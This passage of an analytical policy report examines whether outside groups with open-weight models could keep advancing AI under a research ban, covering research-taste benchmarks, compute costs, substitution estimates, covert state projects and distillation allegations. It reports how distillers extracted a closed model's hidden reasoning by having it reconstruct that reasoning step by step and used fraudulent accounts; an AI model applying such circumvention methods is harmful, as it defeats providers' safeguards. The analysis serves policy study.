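All of these results depend on both engineering skill and research taste, so a model's excellent code could mask its poor judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model under test proposes experiments in words and interprets the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The second agent may not fill in missing details or suggest what to do next.

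The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that no model can train on them. They published one task that they left out of the benchmark. In it, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages, some with very little data. The goal is for a small model trained on the selection to predict good-quality text as well as possible. Each attempt at a task gets 40 hours of computing on one H100.

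For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and took the best attempt on each. They calculated a compute multiplier, *H* / *M*, where *H* is the number of chip-hours the best human needed to reach a given score and *M* is the number the model needed. If the human used 40 chip-hours and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2. They also compared final scores on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best human's solution scores 1.

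| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best human on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 0.59 (0.33–1.49) | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 0.45 (0.31–0.71) | 0.89 |
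| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 0.09 (0.04–0.19) | 0.23 |

GLM-5.3 was about as good at choosing experiments as GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both got 89% of the way from the naive solution to the best human's, but they were much slower than the leading closed models. GLM-5.3 needed about 3.9 times as much chip time as Opus 5.5 (2.30 / 0.59). This is a serious handicap for outsiders, who are likely to be short of chips.

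The frontier's multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, so a factor of 3.9 corresponds to about six months of progress (log₂ 3.9 × 3.0 ≈ 5.9). This rough estimate is within the range of other estimates of the capability lag. The intervals in the table are wide because the multipliers vary enormously from task to task, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's result. The study also came out before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

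In TasteVal, a closed model wrote the open models' code, so the results don't measure a fully open pipeline. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it wrote its own code and 0.84 when a second agent wrote it. GLM-5.3 might lose more if it is a weaker programmer. Kimi K3 did everything itself in PostTrainBench, which suggests that the loss wouldn't be disastrous.

Even the strongest models had some bad habits when running experiments. The best human experts first measured how much their scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas the humans usually changed one thing at a time. Over a long project, an agent like this could easily accumulate apparent improvements that are just noise.

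TasteVal also doesn't test the first decision in any project, what to work on. *TastyBench* calls this strategic taste, as opposed to the tactical taste involved in designing experiments and analysing results. The nearest test for AI research is TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark in which a model picks the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time. The original study tested models including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and the highest score was 60%. That is barely better than chance, since guessing would produce a score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 trials.

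It may be possible to train this sort of judgement. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that eleven frontier models, both open and closed, were hardly better than chance at judging research pitches in management studies. Language models further trained on journals' publication decisions did better than both the frontier models and human experts. An outsider could train an open model in the same way. But the data would be harder to find for AI research, where many of the most valuable results are trade secrets. Predicting what a journal will accept also isn't the same as predicting what will work.

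### What agents do at OpenAI

Benchmark tasks are artificial, so it is useful to know how agents do on the work that researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

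These figures cover only OpenAI's own agents. No open-weight model has taken the same test, but one would probably do somewhat worse, given the lag on other measures. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise since March may not be due only to better agents. People tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, which makes 46% a poor estimate of how much research an agent could do alone.

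Success depended heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The second task is pure engineering, so agents still have gaps in engineering as well as in taste. This code has to be fast and reliable across thousands of chips, which is much harder than getting a short script to pass its tests. An outsider working on small models could avoid most of this difficulty, but a state project trying to match the frontier could not.

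OpenAI's agents also do very little of the strategic work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier analysis that divided research into six phases, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Between January and August, researchers increasingly used agents to build and run experiments, but using them for high-level planning "remained rare". Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company's view that humans are still central to AI development. Researchers may keep choosing directions themselves partly out of habit and enjoyment, but weak results on TASTE suggest that they also have good reason to.

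### The case that coding skill is enough

On the more worrying reading, automatic scoring makes coding skill sufficient for much of AI research. Much of the field consists of improving a measured number, such as the error on unseen text, a kernel's running time or a benchmark score. On these problems a model can make many attempts instead of relying on good judgement, and software such as Bayesian optimisation can steer the search. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports gains from this kind of loop of trying and scoring in three central parts of AI development, namely network design, the choice of training data and training algorithms. Its harness is also meant to supply some of the interpretation that the simple loop lacks, by giving the agent a store of existing knowledge and a separate component that analyses each result.

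Defenders of this view can also point out that most human research isn't very original. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, from tuning a known recipe, through combining or modifying published methods, to inventing something new. No submission from either the models or the human experts counted as an invention. Of the humans' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. If ordinary progress in AI comes mainly from combining known methods and testing the result, a model could still contribute a great deal without inventing anything.

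In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the skills relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Among the open models, Kimi K3's compute multiplier on TasteVal is five times that of Kimi K2.5. This suggests that what open models can't do today is a poor guide to what they will be able to do a year into a ban.

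### The case that narrow gains don't add up

The other reading is that success on narrow, scored tasks doesn't amount to progress at the frontier. Before an agent starts such a task, someone has already done an important part of the work by picking a problem, deciding how to measure success and making sure that the measurement is quick and reliable. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, both models they tested lost more than half their efficiency. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance, and the human experts weren't tested with hidden scoring, so their efficiency might fall as much. Still, the result is relevant because frontier researchers often have to work without a clean score.

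The speed of improvement also depends on the measure. The compute multiplier was doubling every 3.0 months, but the quality of the final result was doubling only every 14.6 months. Models' ability to reach a good answer sooner is improving much faster than their ability to find a better one. In another of Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, models predict an experiment's score before anyone runs it. Accurate predictions would save a lot of chip time. Models are halfway from a naive guess to the best possible accuracy, and on the current trend they will be 90% of the way there in October 2030.

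Small gains may also fail to combine. Two changes that each help a training run can overlap or conflict, and a technique that raises one benchmark may lower others. Karpathy's 20 improvements did work together on a larger model, which is some evidence against this worry, but that model was still small. The PostTrainBench agents did not face this problem, because each of their models only had to pass one test.

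The disagreement has a large effect on forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the chance of a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes AI research accelerate faster and faster, rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the skills TasteVal doesn't measure, above all choosing problems, improve as fast as the ones it does. Sceptics deny this, and the TASTE results give them some support.

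A second calculation shows how much self-sustaining progress depends on removing humans from research altogether. It uses an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress sustains itself if each gain in AI capability speeds up research enough to produce the next. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which is equivalent to about 15% (ln 2 / 4.6) more experiment compute per point. If AI runs the whole lab, that rate is enough for self-sustaining progress over most of the range that Cunningham's team considers plausible. If a third of the research budget still goes to human researchers, it is enough only in the upper half of that range, and if experiments also take up more than about 30% of the budget, it isn't enough at all.

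So premise 2 is already true for one important kind of work. An open-weight model can improve kernels, training data and post-training recipes when someone gives it a clear score to improve and enough chip time. The evidence doesn't show that such a model could run an entire research programme, which the frontier labs' own models don't yet do.

Outsiders don't need to automate everything, though. A skilled researcher can choose the problem, write the scoring script, check for cheating and leave the open model to run hundreds of experiments. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep frontier coding agents. A small group would get less from an open model, and it would be short of people with good research taste, since the best of them mostly work at the frontier labs.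 But if a ban put some of those people out of work, or frustrated them, they might be easier for an outside group to hire.

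## How much research can be done without a frontier data centre

Premise 3 is that outsiders have enough computing power for AI research, which requires chips for both inference and experiments. In small projects like autoresearch, inference takes more hardware than the experiments do. But experiments can grow almost without limit, and most outsiders would run short of chips for experiments rather than for inference.

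### Running the model

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. At four bits each, or half a byte, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

which is 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 of them (1,400 / 80 = 17.5). Activating only a few experts at a time saves arithmetic rather than memory, because the next piece of text may need different ones.

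The chips also need working memory for the text that the agent reads and writes, which adds up when an agent handles a large codebase and hours of logs. H100s usually come eight to a server, so a realistic minimum is three servers. Their 24 chips have 1.92 terabytes of memory in total, which leaves about half a terabyte for working memory. That is enough for one copy of the model to serve several agents at once.

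Smaller models need much less memory. The Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters needs about 118 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it fits on two H100s. At 16 bits it needs 470 gigabytes, which fits on a single eight-chip server with 640. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which TTT-Discover used, needs about 60 gigabytes at four bits and fits on one H100.

The smaller models are also less capable. Qwen3 came out 15 months before Kimi K3. If both models were typical of their dates, Mozilla's trends imply that Kimi K3 could handle tasks roughly 7 to 14 times as long. An outsider's agent running on one server would therefore be useful on short, automatically scored tasks but would need human help much more often on longer ones.

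A weaker model also wastes more compute on experiments. On TasteVal, Kimi K2.5 needed five times as much chip time as Kimi K3 to get equally good results, so an outsider who chooses a weaker model to save compute on inference may use more compute overall. Renting access to a hosted copy of a strong model avoids this trade-off, but the host can see the requests.

The experiments in the previous section were tiny by industry standards. Eight H100s running all year supply about 70,000 chip-hours, enough for 1,750 of TasteVal's 40-hour attempts. A small group can clearly do a lot of research of this kind, but it's less clear whether that would get anyone to the frontier.

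### What past innovations cost

One way to find out is to look at how much computing power earlier advances took. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. All 36 had been used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of their day, or in their direct predecessors. For each improvement, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, the researchers used on all the models they trained for the paper, and how fast their hardware was.

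The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took little computing power to develop. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced it, trained every model on one machine with eight P100 chips, which together are less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The whole paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would complete in three and a half hours.

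About half of the 36 innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s. About half would also have fitted under another limit Barnett considered, which capped total FLOP at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. A quarter used almost no FLOP, because they produce the same mathematical result more efficiently and can be checked without training a full model. Some of these still need many chips at once. Research on ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many processors, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

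Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This supports the position of his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. But he acknowledges the result's weaknesses, several of which matter for outsiders.

The estimates leave out unpublished failed experiments, of which there may be many. They also leave out most of the later work of checking that an idea holds up in large models, which can cost far more than the original research. Finally, they exclude closed labs' unpublished innovations and all post-training research, which has traditionally needed less computing power but is becoming more expensive.

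The figure of eight H100s also understates what current research uses, because the sample includes papers from as early as 2016 and the hardware behind a typical innovation has grown by a factor of 2.14 a year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP (the FLOP figure excludes innovations that use almost none). The same trend implies roughly 200 H100s for 2026, which is already more than most small groups have.

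The trend might show only that the labs got richer, because researchers use the chips they have, whether or not they need them all. Barnett points out that a team short of chips could run them for longer, stop unpromising experiments early and look for ideas that take less compute to test.

### Why scale still matters

Even if an outsider can discover an idea cheaply, it may bring little benefit on cheap hardware. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models, removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more computing each model needed to reach the same performance.

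Gundlach and colleagues express the result as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs *C* FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one needs *C* / *f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*). They let this gain change with *C*, whereas people often treat it as a single number.

Most improvements turned out to be worth less than a factor of two each. Even with generous allowances for innovations that the team couldn't test, the total gain at small scale was below 100. Two changes were worth much more in large training runs:

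- Developers replaced LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time, with transformers. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's figure for training budgets in 2023, this is worth a factor of 352.
- They corrected the rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more text. At the same scale, this is worth a factor of 3.7.

The improvements that work equally well at any scale contribute another factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of progress would have produced about a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better chips over ten years.

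The figure of 352 is uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the team extended its trend lines over several orders of magnitude to reach 2023 computing budgets. The direction of the effect is more certain, because it appeared within the range they tested. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computing as the LSTM to reach modest performance, and one twenty-ninth as much to reach better performance.

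The study also supports the earlier worry that narrow gains are smaller when combined than they are separately. Multiplying the individual improvements predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but a model with all of them achieved only a 7.9-fold gain. An agent that tests each change separately could easily overestimate its progress by this much.

Small experiments can also give the wrong answer. The old rule for dividing a training budget came from OpenAI research in 2020, and later researchers traced its error partly to the small models used. Epoch AI gives an example of an idea that looked less useful in small experiments than it was. Multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique from 2019, did little for the small models its developers tested it on, but became important once models grew large enough for memory to be a problem. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a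 network in a stable range, helped at every size.

### How both findings can be true

Barnett measured how much compute it takes to develop an innovation, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the innovation improves training efficiency at a given scale. The transformer was one of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that took the least compute to develop, and it produced by far the largest efficiency gain in the other study. A team with eight old chips could invent it. But if that team had also been limited to very small training runs, the transformer would have made those runs about eight times more efficient, rather than 352 times.

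Recognising a good idea might be the hardest part of research for an outsider. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry researchers who say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. A small group with a coding agent running continuously could collect a hundred promising ideas without being able to tell which one would prove as important as the transformer.

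Outsiders may not be stuck with this problem, because the labs' choices could have helped to cause it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. The paper illustrates the effect with an extreme case in which capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Suppose *T* is 10. Raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until *T* grows too. If AI really worked like this, an outsider with a fixed number of chips would soon stop benefiting from better algorithms. But people who knew that they would never have more chips would presumably look for algorithms that do well on the chips they have. Nobody knows how many of those there are to find,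 since the best-funded researchers have had little reason to look.

### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

A downloaded model gives outsiders cheap research labour, so it matters a lot whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write total research effort as

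*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *K* is experiment compute, *L* is the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.

If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements. Extra labour then helps less and less, and research effort approaches a ceiling that only more compute can raise. When the two have equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting level. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but with equal weights, doubling research effort takes four times the labour.

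Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labs responded by using much more compute per researcher, that suggests compute can do much of researchers' work. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

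They then repeated the calculation, this time measuring *K* as the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. Each such experiment became more expensive, because those models grew faster than computing got cheaper. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although σ cannot be negative in the model. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

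So the answer depends on whether research needs compute in general or near-frontier experiments in particular, and the data are too poor to settle it. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each lab spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

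Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, makes the case against a hard bottleneck. Davidson was responding partly to Epoch AI, which had pointed to an estimate of σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. On that value, a lab with unlimited AI researchers and no new chips could progress only about six times as fast as today. Davidson finds this implausibly low and doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research:

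- The economic studies usually compare cases in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two. Automation could change the ratio by many orders of magnitude.
- They measure the effect of hiring more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making everyone at a lab as good as its best employee would speed up progress sixfold.
- Research can make experiments cheaper. A lab that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, as long as it doesn't also make the models in them more capable.

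A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the frontier count, and that those don't get cheaper because the frontier keeps moving. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this answer. If a few old ideas become more valuable as training runs grow, measured progress can continue for years without many new discoveries.

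Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, defining it as software progress equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, achieved in under a year without more hardware.

More recent work has not settled the question. Scher wrote in June 2026 that no one has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) acknowledges that experiment compute could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of its model. The TasteVal results suggest that good judgement saves compute, but a task that fits within 40 hours on one chip is weak evidence about research on models thousands of times larger.

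The formula also gives an outsider's research effort as a share of a frontier lab's, shown in the last column below. The column assumes that the outsider has as much research labour as the lab but only 1% of its experiment compute, and that compute and labour have equal weight.

| σ | Basis | Ceiling on the lab's speed-up from unlimited labour | Outsider's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Near the low end of economic estimates | 2× | 2% |
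| 0.71 | Approximate value for US manufacturing | 6× | 4% |
| 0.83 | Low end of Davidson's range | 32× | 6% |
| 1 | High end of Davidson's range | None | 10% |
| 2.58 | Estimate based on total research compute | None | 35% |

The difference between 0.71 and 1 matters a great deal to a frontier lab that wants to automate its research, because it determines whether there is a ceiling at all. It matters much less to the outsider, whose effort is at most a tenth of the lab's at either value. Labour comes close to replacing the missing chips only under the highest estimate. Assuming that the outsider has as much labour as the lab is also generous, since AI researchers run on chips too.

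The equal weights are a guess, and the results are sensitive to them. At σ = 0.71, lowering the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the ceiling from about 6 to about 56.

### A secret project under a chip-backed ban

In its *AI 2040* scenario, which contains Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimated how far a state could get in secret if an agreement controlled nearly all the world's chips. In one branch, a covert project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029 in the scenario, with roughly half used for AI research and development. The covert project would therefore have about 0.5% as much computing power as everyone else's research.

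The group expects such projects to be very slow. Astral Codex Ten relays an estimate that a state keeping 1.5% of existing chips would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The 500,000 H100-equivalents are 0.25% of the 2029 total, so on the same assumptions that project would presumably take longer. But it could have more chips. The group's central estimate is that China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents with a year's preparation, before allowing for detection.

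These forecasts assume that computing power is a main driver of progress. If labour could easily replace experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, the shortage of chips would slow a covert project much less. The forecasts also depend on how much the project learns from others. Plan A makes all AI research public, so a covert project could read about every new algorithm. To limit how much it gains this way, the plan slows algorithmic research and has the official developers improve mainly by adding chips, since an outsider can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. If the official developers made rapid algorithmic progress instead, the covert project would benefit too and need less time.

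In the scenario, the agreement begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. The forecasters say covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began later, deep into an intelligence explosion. A state would then start with a better model and need to discover less for itself.

Readers of the scenario raised further doubts in a discussion with the AI Futures Project. One argued that most graphics cards fail after about five years of use, which would seriously hurt a project that couldn't replace them and make the estimate too short. Another expected researchers to discover an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, in which case a small share of the world's chips might be plenty.

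Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, described in the same discussion how a smaller project might become dangerous during a longer pause. He imagined a world that had dismantled its chip industry, in which a covert project with 100,000 graphics cards kept working through the 2030s. By 2040 it might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from fully automating AI research. He offered this as a possibility rather than a forecast, and said the answer wasn't obvious from the group's model.

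### What each outside actor could afford

The table below shows how long four jobs would take on three amounts of hardware. For the jobs given in FLOP, it assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and 40% of that in practice. It also assumes that the work divides perfectly between the chips, which makes the largest cluster look faster than it would be.

| Job | 8 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 500,000 H100s |
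|---|---|---|---|
| An experiment of 10²¹ FLOP, enough for about half of past innovations | 4 days | 42 minutes | Seconds |
| Median innovation in 2028 on the current trend, 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 years | 29 days | 1.4 hours |
| Training DeepSeek-V3, 2.8 million chip-hours | 40 years | 4 months | 6 hours |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B, 30.8 million chip-hours | 440 years | 3.5 years | 3 days |

A small group with one eight-chip server couldn't load Kimi K3. It could run a smaller model on two chips and use the other six for experiments, or rent a stronger model and use all eight for experiments. That is enough to improve kernels, training data and post-training recipes, and perhaps to come up with an idea for a better kind of network, but not to train a large model from scratch or test that idea at scale. Scher expects rogue academics and other researchers with few resources to make progress slowly,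 or through a new paradigm, if at all. They could still publish an idea and leave the large-scale test to someone with more chips.

Established developers can already afford serious research. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which was trained in 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on faster H100s and performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek's figure corresponds to about 1,900 chips running for two months, though some people doubt it and it excludes earlier research. A company on that scale could also afford the 1,000 H100s of Barnett's median innovation in 2028. Chips still limit how quickly these companies can advance. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

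A covert state project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could run about 10,000 copies of Kimi K3 on half of them and use the other half to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in half a day. Unlike a small group, it could test most ideas at a realistic scale. It would be far behind any lab that was still advancing at full speed, but if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, the project might eventually reach that level. The 500,000 figure assumes a chip-backed ban. Under a frontier-only ban, the state could use every chip it owned or could buy.

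## Whether open models would keep improving if the frontier labs stopped

Premise 4 is that outsiders' progress would continue without the frontier labs. An open-weight developer can stay a few months behind the leader in two ways. A follower trains on the outputs of the leader's models and copies ideas that the leader has published or shown to work. An independent developer does its own research and is behind only because it started later or has fewer chips.

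Both can produce the same steady lag, so benchmark scores can't tell them apart. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a US think tank, makes this point about the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models. After a ban, though, the two would behave very differently. Suppose the frontier froze when open models were *L* months behind, and they kept up their usual pace until they caught up. After *t* months (with *t* greater than *L*), their lead over the frozen frontier would be

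*q* × (*t* − *L*),

measured in months of progress at the old pace. Here *q* is the share of that pace that open developers could sustain alone. It is 1 for a fully independent developer and 0 for a pure follower. With a five-month lag, two years of ban would put the independent developer 19 months past the frontier and leave the follower level with it. A developer with a *q* of 0.25 would be a little under five months ahead.

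A ban on automated research alone would slow the frontier labs but not stop them, because people could still improve models by hand. Open models that follow the labs would then keep improving too, at the same slower pace.

### What distillation can transfer

Distillation is the most direct form of following. In the original version, from 2015, a student model learns to match the probability that a teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token *v* a probability of *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *s*(*v*), training tries to minimise

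Σ *p*(*v*) × log[*p*(*v*) / *s*(*v*)],

which is zero when the two agree on every token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) contrasts this with training the student directly on text that the teacher wrote. Providers of closed models don't reveal the full probabilities, so their competitors have to use the text.

A developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The answers are much more useful if they include the reasoning that led to them, but closed developers usually hide that reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Distillers also used Claude to grade answers and to invent tasks for training other models.

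Distillation can work with little data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from early 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics test. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Small students also tend to know fewer facts than their teachers, so distillation seems to transfer ways of reasoning more easily than knowledge.

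Reinforcement learning is now a large part of building a strong model, and distillation can't replace it because the model has to learn from scores on its own attempts. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert points out that generating these attempts takes most of the compute, which a distiller still has to supply. Distillation mainly helps beforehand, by making the model good enough to solve some of the problems so that it has successes to learn from.

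Developers can manage without even that help. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a base model using only reinforcement learning, without giving it examples of reasoning. The method worked, although *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes the result as less efficient and slightly wonky.

### The allegations

Anthropic has published most of the figures on distillation by Chinese companies:

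| Company | When Anthropic reported it, or period covered | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their figures would count some exchanges twice. The February cases involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which reports the largest figure, says Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The targets included software engineering, kernel development and long tasks, all useful for automated research. Anthropic also says Moonshot answered some of its own users' requests with Claude instead of Kimi and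 kept the exchanges for training.

In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies and calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", CyberScoop reports. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure left out the cost of data from distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Three weeks later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

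China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusation, though CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that the ministry also defends distillation as common in both countries. The figures come from Anthropic, a competitor that wants tighter controls on China. But Anthropic says it traced some of the traffic to specific researchers, and it seems unlikely that all of this is invented. It is harder to judge how much the distillation helped.

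### How much the copying matters

Lambert argues that distillation is useful but not the main reason for Chinese progress. In February he guessed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax a combined total of 150 to 400 billion. Olmo 3, a fully open American model that Lambert worked on, was trained on 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage. He accepted that a total as large as Moonshot's and MiniMax's could meaningfully improve a model, but thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make almost no difference.

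Alibaba's later campaign was much larger, at 151 million exchanges. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, that would be about 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or at least 75 times Olmo 3's dataset. Anthropic also says that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. So Lambert's February estimate understates what the biggest distillers were doing by summer.

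But his main argument doesn't depend on the amount of data. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after the release of Kimi K3, he describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process, most of which the developer has to do alone. More data doesn't remove the later steps. The strongest teacher also isn't always the best one, because some models' outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. Good prompts are often harder to get than good answers, which may explain why, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude.

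Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the agencies allege that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out about five weeks before K3, which Lambert thinks was too late for it to have mattered. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (July 2026) also pointed to a lack of evidence. Five weeks could be enough for some late fine-tuning, but not for most of the work on a model that size. Older Claude models could have contributed more.

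The cleanest test would be to cut a Chinese developer off from American models and see whether its own models kept improving, but nobody has done this yet. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted in April that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as American companies got better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro in the autumn may not count against his prediction, because OpenAI was still accusing the company of distillation weeks before the release.

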